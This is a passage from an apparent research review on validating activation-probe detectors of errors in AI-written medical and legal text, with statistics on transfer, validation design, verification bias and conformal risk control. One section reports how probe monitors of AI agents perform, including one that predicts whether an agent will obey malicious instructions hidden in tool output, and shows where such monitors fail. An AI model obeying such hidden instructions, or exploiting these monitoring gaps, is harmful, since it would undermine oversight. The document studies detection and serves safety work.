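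Azizian and colleagues tried the same idea with six training tasks and found large drops in performance on the seventh. No weighted combination of the six probes' directions matched a probe trained on the target task, and a more complex detector with 16 small networks did no better than a linear probe.

These results conflict less than the two titles suggest. A weak signal shared by many tasks, plus a stronger one specific to each, would explain both the 70% and the 79%. Forty-one datasets may also capture more of the shared signal than six can. The remaining difference may come from who wrote the answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues took wrong answers from multiple-choice options or had another model write them, while Azizian and colleagues used each model's own answers. In the pilot by Lee and colleagues, the error direction for pre-written answers was almost at right angles to the one for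 a model's own answers, with a cosine of about −0.1.

A better test would train a probe on the generator's own answers across dozens of tasks. It would then compare the probe's performance on an unseen task with that of a probe trained for that task and that of Orgad and colleagues' confidence control.

A hospital can retrain a linear probe without waiting for that test, because retraining takes few examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Lee and colleagues found that error directions had an average cosine of only 0.12 across datasets, but they also say that a modest labelled set is enough to adapt a probe to a new domain. Measuring the new probe's sensitivity takes more labelling, since at a 3% error rate a pharmacist would have to check more than 3,000 lines to find 100 errors.

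### New patients and document styles

None of these studies compared patient groups, though there is better evidence on document styles. A detector tested only on adults' summaries may never have processed a dose calculated from a child's weight, and no published figure shows how much its sensitivity would fall.

Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes on RAGTruth and tested them, without retraining, on a second benchmark, HaluEval. The table gives the range across their four observer models.

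| Type of text | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summaries | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | not in the dataset | 0.682–0.804 |

The probes lost between 0.10 and 0.17 AUROC on HaluEval's summaries, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries. A label such as "summarisation" is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another organisation's documents.

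A detector can also learn to recognise a type of document instead of an error. One of RAGTruth's tasks is to turn structured data into prose. Dubanowska and colleagues note that 86% of Llama-2-7B's responses to this task contained errors, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. They found that a rule that flags every response to the structured-data task and nothing else scored 0.712, while four published detectors scored between 0.704 and 0.746.

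A hospital's detector could also earn a good overall score by recognising surgical drafts, if those contained most of the errors, but that would not help it find the wrong line within a draft. Reporting results separately for each document type exposes this problem. When Rathmayr and colleagues separated their results by task, their largest observer scored between 0.838 and 0.880 within each task, against 0.894 overall, so their probe does not depend mainly on telling tasks apart.

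A detector can also fail when the wording changes. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. Probes on some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked the negated statements almost perfectly backwards. Probes on middle layers worked on both forms. Discharge summaries contain many negations ("stop aspirin", "no longer takes warfarin"), so a test set should too.

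### A new base rate

Rathmayr and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5, and their probe's F1 fell from 0.76 to about 0.40 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the two generators with low error rates. Its ranking declined much less, with an AUROC of 0.811 for GPT-4 and 0.824 for GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with an average of 0.857 across all six generators.

Most of the fall in F1 comes from the lower base rate of errors. If the probe caught between 70% and 90% of errors on the full set, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the lower base rate alone would reduce F1 to between 0.43 and 0.59. Weaker ranking and a badly placed threshold probably account for the rest.

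The scores are also less reliable as probabilities within single tasks. The average gap between the predicted and actual error rates was 0.07 to 0.09 on the full test set but reached 0.12 within single tasks. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that anyone with a different base rate must set their own threshold.

Combining the probe with a text-only classifier helped but did not solve the problem. It raised overall AUROC from 0.894 to 0.924 and F1 on the two low-error generators to between 0.56 and 0.58.

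Improving the generator can make a detector more annoying to use. Suppose the discharge detector catches 70% of wrong lines and flags 10% of correct ones. If a better generator reduces the share of lines that are wrong from 5% to 1%, the share of flags that point to real errors falls from about 27% to under 7%, and pharmacists may stop taking them seriously.

### An updated generator

Updating the generator changes the errors that a detector has to find. If the detector is a probe that uses the generator's own activations, the update also changes its input. Rathmayr and colleagues avoid the second problem by probing a separate observer model, whose middle-layer activations they compress to 512 numbers.

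Each probe was trained on 15,090 responses from six generators and tested on 450 responses from each generator. With the largest observer, AUROC ranged from 0.811 on GPT-4's responses to 0.916 on Llama-2-13B's. Because all six generators also appeared in the training data, these scores do not measure how well the probes work on responses from a new generator.

To test the probe on unseen generators, the researchers removed one generator at a time from the training data and refitted the probe. With the amount of training data held constant, the average AUROC changed by less than 0.005. This test was too easy because the other five generators had answered the same prompts, so the probe had still trained on the test prompts and their source documents. When the researchers also removed those prompts from the training data, the average change was −0.003, with changes for individual generators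 ranging from −0.018 to +0.013. They estimate that AUROC falls by at most about 0.02 on an unseen generator.

This is encouraging, and it agrees with the small losses that Obeso and colleagues saw when their probes scored another model's text. But all six generators date from 2023, and newer models may make subtler errors. GPT-4, the most accurate generator, made errors in only 42 of its 450 responses, so the estimate for it is imprecise. Rathmayr and colleagues make no claims about medicine or law.

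A probe fitted to one observer probably won't work on another, so switching observers means extracting the activations again and refitting the probe, which takes under an hour on one data-centre processor. The advantage of using an observer is that a hospital can keep a copy of an open one and decide when to change it, whereas the vendor decides when the generator changes.

Whether a probe on the generator's own activations still works on a new version depends largely on how the developer made that version. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to two further-trained successors of each. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053. The cosine of 35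 degrees is 0.82, so most of the signal still lies along the old direction, whereas the directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles.

The choice of token may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for the authorship of texts before and after this kind of further training. The probes transferred with little loss at the tokens of the text, but only partially at the position where the model forms its answer. A detector that scores the tokens of each dose might therefore work better after an update than one that scores the last token of a prompt. Neither study tested error detectors, so this needs to be tested before it is relied on.

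Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a truthfulness probe on a model after further training, and the probe's accuracy rose from about 70% to 75%. However, the training had taught the model to judge truthfulness on the same data, so this update was unusually favourable to the probe.

In all of these tests, the old and new versions shared a base model. If Epic replaced GPT-4o with a model trained from scratch, a probe's old weights would be meaningless. The two models might have different numbers of activations, and even if the numbers matched, the hundredth activation in one would have no particular relation to the hundredth in the other.

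### Changed computing settings

Running a language model at lower numerical precision, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, saves memory but slightly changes the activations. During development, Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally fitted probes at one precision and ran them at another, which lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. Few buyers would think to ask about precision, but the largest drop was eight times the loss they estimated for an unseen generator.

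*Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) reports that compressed models keep internal representations of truth similar to those of the originals. The two findings can both be true if the signal survives compression but shifts enough that the probe's old weights and threshold no longer fit. In that case, refitting the probe at the new precision should recover much of the loss.

Rathmayr and colleagues made the only available comparison between machines. They extracted activations again on a rented processor of the same type, and the probe's AUROC was the same to four decimal places.

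A probe can also depend on the input format. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement rotated the probe's direction by almost 90 degrees in many layers. Rathmayr and colleagues require the same template in training and use.

Their software also shortens any input longer than 4,096 tokens by cutting from the end, where the response is. The longest RAGTruth test input was only about two-thirds of that limit, but a patient's record could easily exceed it. The software might then discard part or all of the response it was supposed to check.

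### Which changes should void an approval?

An approval for a medication error detector should name the document type, the patient group, the threshold, the input template, and the model that supplies the activations, including its version and precision. These details largely determine whether the detector works. The table lists a proposed response to a change in each one. The proposals are judgements based on the evidence above, not a summary of existing rules.

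| Change | Effect in tests | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| New task or error type | AUROC often near 0.5 | Void the approval; train and validate a new probe |
| Different model supplies the activations | Old weights do not apply | Void the approval; train and validate a new probe |
| Further training of that model | AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053, for probes of harmful requests | Retest on newly labelled drafts |
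| New generator, same observer | AUROC fell by about 0.02 at most | Retest on newly labelled drafts |
| New patients or document style | For styles, from no loss to a loss of 0.17 AUROC; no data for patients | Retest on local drafts |
| New base rate | F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.40, AUROC much less | Reset the threshold and measure the error rates again |
| New precision or input template | AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 for precision | Rerun the original test set |

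Some retests take much more work than others. After a change of precision, the hospital can rerun the detector on its original test drafts, because their labels are still correct, and compare the new scores with the old ones, which could take an afternoon. After a generator update, the old drafts no longer represent the errors the detector will have to find, so pharmacists have to label new ones. A detector that fails any retest should lose its approval until the developer fixes it.

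A regulator could approve some of these changes in advance if the developer runs the specified test each time. That works only if the developer knows about the change. The hospital in Groningen could not choose the model behind its drafting tool, and a vendor could switch models or lower their precision without any visible sign in the drafts. Approval should therefore require the vendor to announce such changes early enough for the hospital to run the retest before they take effect.

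## How should a validation study be designed?

A good validation study runs the finished detector once on consecutive real outputs. Experts label both flagged and unflagged outputs without knowing which were flagged. Most of the work is finding enough errors. If 1% of outputs contain a mistake, reviewers read about 100 outputs for each one that does. Planting errors in the text or checking only the flagged outputs can produce badly wrong figures, though either would save much of that work.

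### Intended use and the unit of analysis

The plan starts with a statement of intended use. For the discharge example, the intended use might be to check adult discharge summaries drafted by GPT-4o and flag medication lines that conflict with the medication record, so that a pharmacist can review them before each summary goes out. From this statement, the researchers know which drafts to sample, what to compare them with and who will act on the flags.

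The plan also has to specify the unit of analysis, the item the study counts as right or wrong. Suppose a detector flags 10% of correct medication lines. If its false alarms are independent, about 65% of fully correct ten-line summaries will have at least one flag. To flag only 10% of those summaries, it would have to flag about 1% of correct lines. A vendor that advertises "90% specificity" could mean that the detector leaves 90% of correct lines unflagged, or 90% of correct summaries.

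*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes the same point about probes that monitor AI agents. A 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% per task when a task contains ten independent checks. Testing more individual checks does not help, because it only makes the per-check estimate more precise, and the study needs the per-task rate.

Units smaller than a line cause a different problem, because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared the phrases that several annotators had marked as wrong in the same AI answers. In 376 cases, one annotator's phrases lay inside the longer ones that the others had marked. A measure that requires identical boundaries gave these cases an average score of 0.03. Their own measure, which only requires one phrase to lie inside the other, gave them 1.00, but it would also give 1.00 if one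 annotator had marked only a single character within the longer phrase.

Scoring whole lines avoids most of this, since a flag is correct if the line contains an error. Investigators should still specify in the plan whether a flag on the dose counts as correct when the error is in the frequency.

### Error types and severity

Before anyone labels a draft, the plan needs a written list of error types, such as wrong drug, dose, frequency or status, and a rule for handling omissions. If the detector cannot flag a missing drug, the study can count each omission as a miss or exclude omissions from the intended use. Dropping them without disclosing it would inflate the sensitivity.

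Reviewers should also grade how much harm each error could do, so that the study can report sensitivity for dangerous errors separately. Otherwise a detector could miss half of the dangerous errors and still score well overall because it catches the minor ones.

### Real outputs and planted errors

The simplest fair sample is every summary the hospital produces in a set period, but a random sample from the same period also works. Either way, nobody can choose convenient cases, and the base rate of errors matches the rate in actual use.

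Research papers often use a different design. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests probes for spam and dishonesty on sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. It also keeps only examples where the model can give the correct answer. These choices suit a study of what a probe detects, but the results are little help in estimating how many of its flags a pharmacist would find useful.

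The table shows how a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would classify 10,000 summaries at two realistic base rates. Each summary counts as one unit.

| | 5% base rate | 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an error | 500 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 400 | 80 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 20 |
| False alarms | 950 | 990 |
| Total flags | 1,350 | 1,070 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 7.5% |
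| Residual error rate | 1.2% | 0.2% |

At a 5% base rate, a pharmacist reads between three and four flagged summaries to find one error, compared with about 13 at a 1% base rate.

Researchers who plant errors in correct text know where every error is, but planted errors can be much easier to find than real ones. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark the wrong words in long image captions. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 66% of the wrong words in planted errors but only 12% of those in real ones. GPT-5.4 marked 61% and 9%. The mix of error types does not explain the gap, since Gemini marked 73% of planted colour errors and 11% of real ones. The gap remained even though the researchers had removed planted errors that a model could spot without looking at the image.

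Testing on planted errors can also overstate how often a detector's flags are right. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao et al., 2026) planted errors in reviews of scientific papers and trained a detector on them. In a test using planted errors in reviews from a conference not included in training, the detector caught 85% of the flawed reviews, and 87% of its flags were right. Two experts then read 1,161 real reviews from that conference and found 20 with errors. The detector caught all 20, but it raised 272 flags in total, so only 7% were right.

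Most of that fall comes from the base rate, which was about half in the planted test and 1.7% in the real reviews. Even with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, this difference would have cut the share of flags that were correct to about 10%. The detector also wrongly flagged more of the correct reviews, 22% compared with roughly 13% in the planted test.

Errors that someone else edits into a draft pose a further problem for probes. The generator didn't make these mistakes, so its activations may lack the pattern that accompanies its own errors. In the pilot by Lee and colleagues, a direction from pre-written answers was useless on the model's own answers, which suggests that this risk is real.

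Planted errors still help with error types that are too rare to sample. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector for mistakes in AI-written mathematical models of business problems. It used three sets: 484 correct models, 1,266 with one planted error each, and 6,292 that language models had written and experts had labelled. Even the largest set contained only 92 models with a wrong objective, compared with 1,126 with a wrong variable. A hospital could plant tenfold insulin doses to test its detector, as long as it reports the result separately from the detector's sensitivity on real errors.

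### The reference standard

For a medication line, a pharmacist could set the reference standard by comparing the line with the patient's record under written rules. For a citation, a lawyer has to find the case and read the cited page. These labels will contain mistakes, and when errors in the documents are rare, even a few wrong labels can distort the measured sensitivity.

Suppose the same detector, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity per line, checks 10,000 medication lines, 5% of which are wrong. Reviewers miss 10% of the errors and mark 2% of the correct lines as wrong, independently of what the detector flags. They label 640 lines as errors, 190 of which are correct. The detector flags 360 of the 450 real errors they labelled and 19 of the 190 mislabelled lines, so its measured sensitivity is 59%. If 1% of the lines were wrong, the same reviewers would measure it at 32%. A 2%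 rate of false labels is optimistic for an AI labeller, given the 15.8% in the audit by Obeso and colleagues.

Faulty labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the reviewers overlook 50 of the 500 errors, all of them among the 100 that the detector missed. The measured sensitivity is then 400 out of 450, or 89%, instead of the true 80%. This could happen when the reviewers and the detector have trouble with the same subtle errors, which is one reason not to rely on a language model to label the test set.

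Reviewers should label lines without seeing the detector's flags, because a flag may lead them to look harder at that line or defer to the detector. The FDA also recommends this in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Two reviewers should label each line independently, and a third can settle disagreements.

Every line also needs the same check. If pharmacists read the full chart for flagged lines but only glance at the others, they will miss errors mainly in the unflagged lines. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

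Agreement between reviewers is a useful check on the labelling rules, but raw agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two pharmacists each mark 50 of 1,000 lines as wrong, and 30 of those lines are the same. They agree on 96% of all lines, but they would agree on 90.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, kappa is 0.58 and each pharmacist confirmed only 60% of the errors the other found, so the rules need revision before the main study begins. A high kappa would not prove the labels right, because both pharmacists could be using the same outdated record.

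Some lines will remain unresolved, such as when the record lists a drug that the patient says they stopped taking. The researchers can calculate the results twice, first counting all such lines as errors and then counting them as correct. If the two results differ a lot, the reference standard is too weak to support the claim.

### Freezing the detector and testing it once

Researchers need separate data for training the probe, choosing the threshold and running the final test. All of a patient's documents should go into the same set. Otherwise the probe may do well on the test partly because it trained on nearly identical text. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a similar precaution for error probes, keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the split. It also describes training a probe on four types of error and testing it on a fifth, which is a good way to find out whether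 the probe can catch unfamiliar errors.

Before the final test, the researchers record the threshold, the model versions and the input template, and do not change them afterward. Comparing several versions of the detector on the test data and keeping the best one inflates the result. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, on 100 errors. If their results vary independently, the best version will typically score about 87%. Real versions would tend to catch the same errors, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

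A developer can repair a detector that fails validation, but must test the repaired version on new data. The developer can still use the old test set for training.

### How many errors are enough?

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of errors in the sample, not the total number of outputs. If a detector's true sensitivity is s and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all n errors in a test is sⁿ. For s = 0.95 and n = 59, this is 0.048. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% or less would therefore catch all 59 errors less than 5% of the time, so catching all 59 shows a sensitivity above 95% with 95% one-sided confidence.

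At a 1% base rate, finding 59 errors takes about 5,900 outputs on average. To be 95% sure of finding that many, the hospital would need roughly 7,300. If two pharmacists each spent one minute on every output, labelling 5,900 would take them almost 200 hours in total. Specificity is far easier to measure, because the same sample contains more than 5,800 correct outputs.

A test that allows no misses would also fail many good detectors. One with a true sensitivity of 98% would pass only about 30% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the number of errors the test must include to 93, and allowing two raises it to 124. The researchers have to choose the number of allowed misses in advance, because extending the test after a miss would give the detector a second chance to pass.

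Since the best probes for long answers catch about 70% of errors, most studies would aim to estimate sensitivity rather than show that it exceeds 95%. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points takes about 246 errors, or about 4,900 outputs at a 5% base rate and 24,600 at 1%. Lin and colleagues report a perfect score on 20 real errors, but this shows only that sensitivity is above 86%, with 95% one-sided confidence.

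These figures assume that each error is independent evidence, which is often untrue of errors from the same patient or document. If a patient's record uses an unusual format, the detector may miss every error in that summary for the same reason. A common adjustment divides the number of errors by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of errors per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Suppose 60 errors come from 20 summaries, three in each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 2, so the sample gives about as much information as 30 independent errors. Catching all 60 would then show a sensitivity above roughly 90%, instead of 95%.

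Another method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data and measures how much the result varies. It should draw whole patients, not individual lines. It fails when the detector missed nothing, because every new sample then has a sensitivity of 100%.

Subgroups often contain too few errors for a precise estimate of sensitivity. If a children's ward supplies six of the 59 errors and the detector catches all six, the study shows only that its sensitivity there is above 61%. The hospital can sample more summaries from that ward, then give them less weight in the overall figure so that the figure still reflects the hospital's usual mix of summaries. If a subgroup still has too few errors, the study should report the resulting wide interval.

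An overall average can also hide where the false alarms occur. In one of Gao's experiments, a monitor that did not use activations raised false alarms in 2.7% of all test cases. Both false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14%.

### Verification bias

Pharmacists check flagged summaries as part of their normal job, so labeling the flags takes almost no extra work. But if nobody checks the unflagged summaries, missed errors go uncounted and the detector appears to catch everything, a problem medical researchers call verification bias.

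Lin and colleagues also checked 200 consecutive flags on real reviews and confirmed that 11 marked actual errors. This is a reasonable estimate of how often the flags are right, about 5.5%, but it doesn't measure sensitivity because the check covered only flags.

Verification bias is an old problem in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, of which 54% had it. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But if 5 in 40 patients with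 normal scans have cancer, there should be about 50 cancers among all 400, and the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged outputs, much as lawyers do with the documents that a search leaves out. The corrected sensitivity is:

sensitivity = (F × a) / (F × a + U × b)

F is the number of flagged outputs, and a is the share of checked flags that are real errors. U is the number of unflagged outputs, and b is the share of audited unflagged outputs that contain an error.

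In the 5% example above, the pharmacists check all 1,350 flags and confirm 400 errors. Suppose the hospital also audits a random tenth of the 8,650 unflagged summaries and finds ten errors in those 865. That implies about 100 missed errors overall and a sensitivity of 400 out of 500, or 80%. Because the audit found only ten errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 69% to 89%.

Small audits are much less informative. If the hospital audited 100 unflagged summaries and found no errors, the formula would give a sensitivity of 100%. But the true residual error rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean about 255 missed errors and a sensitivity of 61%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their cancer example, where reducing the number of cancers found after normal scans from two to one raised the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They conclude that the standard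 corrections are inadequate when a study finds few missed cases.

The drafts to audit also have to be chosen at random. If reviewers choose drafts that look suspicious, they will find more errors than they would in a random sample, and the formula will overstate the number of misses. A firm can audit some groups, such as citations with scores just below the threshold, more heavily if it calculates each group's error rate separately.

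The same approach works when a firm uses both a probe and a database lookup. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it for three prostate cancer screening tests. The firm would group citations by their combination of results from the two tools, estimate the error rate in each group from the checked citations, and apply that rate to the unchecked ones. It would still need to check a random sample of the citations that neither tool flagged.

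### Reporting standards for diagnostic tests

Medicine already has a checklist for studies like this. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends the earlier STARD 2015 standard to AI tests. More than 240 people took part in the process, which added or modified 18 items. Related guidelines cover prediction models, early clinical trials of decision-support tools and language models in medicine.

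The structure of STARD-AI fits error detectors well, although it does not mention them. The detector corresponds to the diagnostic test and the error to the disease. Researchers following the checklist report whether they set the threshold in advance, whether the cases were consecutive, who labelled them and whether the labellers knew the test results. They also report the full table of test results against the reference standard, confidence intervals, the intended sample size and whether the data reflect how common the condition is in practice.

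*AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing commercial tools that detect AI-written text, shows that researchers can use the checklist outside medical diagnosis. One checklist item covers how the developers trained and tested the AI, but the protocol can report only that the vendors do not disclose this. Hospitals may run into the same problem.

A reporting standard sets no minimum accuracy, so a study could complete every item and still report a sensitivity of 40%. Using a checklist also does not guarantee a complete report. In one copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, from a study of an acoustic test, the entries for sample size and error analysis are blank.

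### What can a frozen test support?

Gao proposes three levels of claim for probes that monitor AI agents, and these also suit error detectors. The lowest is that the probe ranks new examples well, which shows that the activations contain a usable signal. The middle is that the probe outperforms a strong detector that uses only the visible text available at the same moment. The highest is that the probe works as an alarm, which requires a threshold chosen on separate data, false alarms within a stated limit, enough real positives in the test, and a useful detection rate.

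Gao tested monitors in four settings and froze each threshold before the final test. "Combined" monitors use both activations and visible text.

| What the monitor predicts | Monitor | AUROC | Detected at the 5% false-alarm threshold | Detected at the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user's request is high-stakes | Combined | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | Combined | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
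| Whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output | Activations, averaged over the request | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Whether an agent will fail a web task | Activations at one token | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

None of the four reached the highest level. The first two reached the middle level because adding activations improved detection, but they fell short of the 80% detection rate that Gao had required.

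The third row shows how an AUROC of 0.922 can coexist with a detection rate of zero. AUROC covers every threshold, while an alarm with few false positives uses only the highest scores. The agent attempted each task ten times, and a false alarm on any harmless attempt counted against the monitor. A few harmless attempts with very high scores were therefore enough to push the threshold above the scores of all the harmful attempts. The ten attempts were a deliberate stress test, and a system that runs each task once might do better. The test also had only 38 cases with a harmful attempt, two fewer than Gao had planned.

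A frozen threshold can also produce more false alarms than intended on new data. In the same setting, Gao's main activation monitor used a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10%, but the actual rate was 18.7%. A rate that high would be very unlikely to occur by chance if the two sets of tasks were alike, so Gao attributes it to a difference between them.

In the web-task setting, Gao had too few harmless cases to set a threshold. The method needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to support a 5% false-alarm limit, by the same calculation as the 59 errors above, and 29 to support a 10% limit. Gao had only 23, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as an abstention, not a success.

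## What can a statistical guarantee promise?

A validation study measures how a detector performs at a threshold that someone has already chosen. With a statistical guarantee, a hospital or firm first names the error rate it can accept, and a procedure then looks for a threshold that meets it. The resulting statistical certificate is a claim about an average over outputs like those in the test data. It does not cover a particular patient, a ward with unusual records or another hospital. In published tests, such guarantees often failed when the data changed.

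### Releasing some outputs and withholding the rest

Selective prediction means releasing the outputs that score as reliable and sending the rest to a person. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) defines a version in which the system answers "I don't know" instead of referring the case to a person. When each output is either right or wrong, selective risk is another name for the residual error rate.

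Selective risk usually falls as answer coverage falls. Suppose a firm's lawyers label 2,000 AI-written citations, find that 120 (6%) are wrong, and rank all 2,000 by the detector's score. The table shows five possible thresholds, from strictest to most lenient.

| Citations released | Answer coverage | Wrong citations released | Selective risk | 95% upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25% | 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
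| 1,000 | 50% | 6 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,500 | 75% | 18 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1,600 | 80% | 27 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 120 | 6.0% | 6.9% |

Withholding the citations with the worst scores finds the most errors per citation checked. The worst 400 contain 93 errors, so a lawyer checking them finds about one error in every four citations. Lowering coverage from 50% to 25% means checking another 500 citations to find five more errors. If the scores were unrelated to the errors, selective risk would stay near 6% in every row.

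### Choosing a threshold step by step

Conformal risk control is a family of methods for choosing the threshold. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a version with these steps:

1. Label a calibration set, which is a random sample of outputs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Fix a list of candidate thresholds in advance. Kotte uses 200, and skips any that would release fewer than 20 calibration outputs.
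3. At each threshold, calculate the share of released outputs that are wrong and add a margin for sampling error. The total is an upper confidence bound on the risk.
4. Start at the strictest threshold and move towards the most lenient, stopping the first time the bound exceeds the target.
5. Use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, there is no certificate.

With a target of 2%, the firm in the example would release 75% of its citations. The next threshold fails even though only 1.7% of the citations released at that threshold were wrong, because the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%.

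*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) found that thresholds chosen from the observed error rate alone, without a margin, exceeded their declared limit in up to 73% of trials.

The stopping rule guards against testing many thresholds and keeping one that passed by luck. If some thresholds on the list are too lenient, the procedure can certify any of them only if the first one it reaches passes. A 95% bound lets that happen at most 5% of the time, regardless of how many thresholds are on the list.

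The choice of bound matters a great deal when errors are rare. The simplest, Hoeffding's, adds a margin that depends only on the confidence level and the number of released outputs. In Kotte's form, it would add 3.5 percentage points for 1,500 citations, so no row of the table would pass. The firm would need about 4,600 released citations with no errors to certify a 2% error rate. The table uses an exact binomial bound, which is much tighter at low error rates and is one of two that *False Sense of Safety* recommends.

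Kotte compared three bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, reliability score and target error rate, using six open models and eight datasets. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 combinations, and the best of the three certified 80. None of the certified thresholds produced an error rate above its target on held-out data from the same dataset, and only one combination did when Kotte repeated the test with four other random splits. However, 72 of the 80 came from one easy task, extracting fields from templated documents, where the average risk was about 3%.

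### Two kinds of average

The original method gives a weaker promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add no upper confidence bound. For outputs that are simply right or wrong, their rule accepts a threshold if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration outputs, k is the number of errors released and α is the target. The guarantee is that the risk is at most α on average, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook treatment, spells out that this average runs over the calibration data as well as the new case. Some hospitals that follow the rule will therefore draw an unlucky calibration set and end up above the target.

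In one of the paper's experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut so that it would miss at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If those results follow a bell curve, about 45% of the splits had miss rates above 10%, although part of the spread comes from having only 781 test images. A hospital calibrates once, so it should prefer a guarantee with a stated confidence level.

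The original method also requires a measure of harm that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, but selective risk can rise. If a stricter threshold in the example withheld 100 more correct citations and no wrong ones, the risk would rise from 18 in 1,500 to 18 in 1,400.

Released errors as a share of all outputs, including withheld ones, satisfy the rule, but that share can be much lower than the selective risk. If a system releases 10% of its citations and 15% of those are wrong, released errors make up 1.5% of all citations. A buyer who sees a 2% guarantee should ask whether the percentage is of all outputs or only of released ones.

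### What the average leaves out

Both versions assume that the calibration outputs and the new outputs come from the same mix of cases. Even when they do, the guarantee can hold overall but fail badly for a group. Suppose 95% of released medication lines belong to adults and 5% to children. If 1% of the adults' lines and 20% of the children's lines are wrong, the overall rate is 1.95%, so a 2% certificate is still valid.

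In real medical data, a guarantee can hold overall but not for every diagnosis or outcome. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested conformal prediction, a related method that gives a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. On images of seven kinds of skin lesion, the guarantee held overall, but the sets included the right diagnosis more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for every other kind, including melanoma. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* found a similar imbalance when GPT predicted deaths from intensive care notes. Overall, the sets included the right outcome more often than the 90% target, but for patients who survived, the rate was notably below 90%.

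The obvious remedy is a separate calibration set for each group, but this takes a lot of labelling. With the exact bound, certifying a 2% error rate at 95% confidence requires at least 149 released outputs from each group, with no errors among them. In *False Sense of Safety*, using a cautious threshold for each group restored validity but lost almost all answer coverage.

No amount of grouping produces a guarantee for one patient. A pharmacist looking at a released insulin dose knows from the certificate that few such lines are wrong, but not whether this one is.

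### How much must the system withhold?

If a generator's error rate is above the target for released outputs, even a perfect detector has to withhold some outputs. The minimum share follows from counting errors. Let μ be the share of all outputs that are wrong, α the target error rate among released outputs, and w the share withheld.

Released outputs make up 1 − w of the total, so if the target is met, released errors are at most α(1 − w) of the total. Withheld errors are at most w, which happens only when every withheld output is wrong. Every error is either released or withheld, so

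μ ≤ α(1 − w) + w

and rearranging gives

w ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Kotte applies this abstention floor to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that picks out names in news articles. The model's average risk was 0.24, on a scale that gives partial credit for partly correct answers. For a target of 0.10, the floor is 0.14 / 0.90, or 15.6%.

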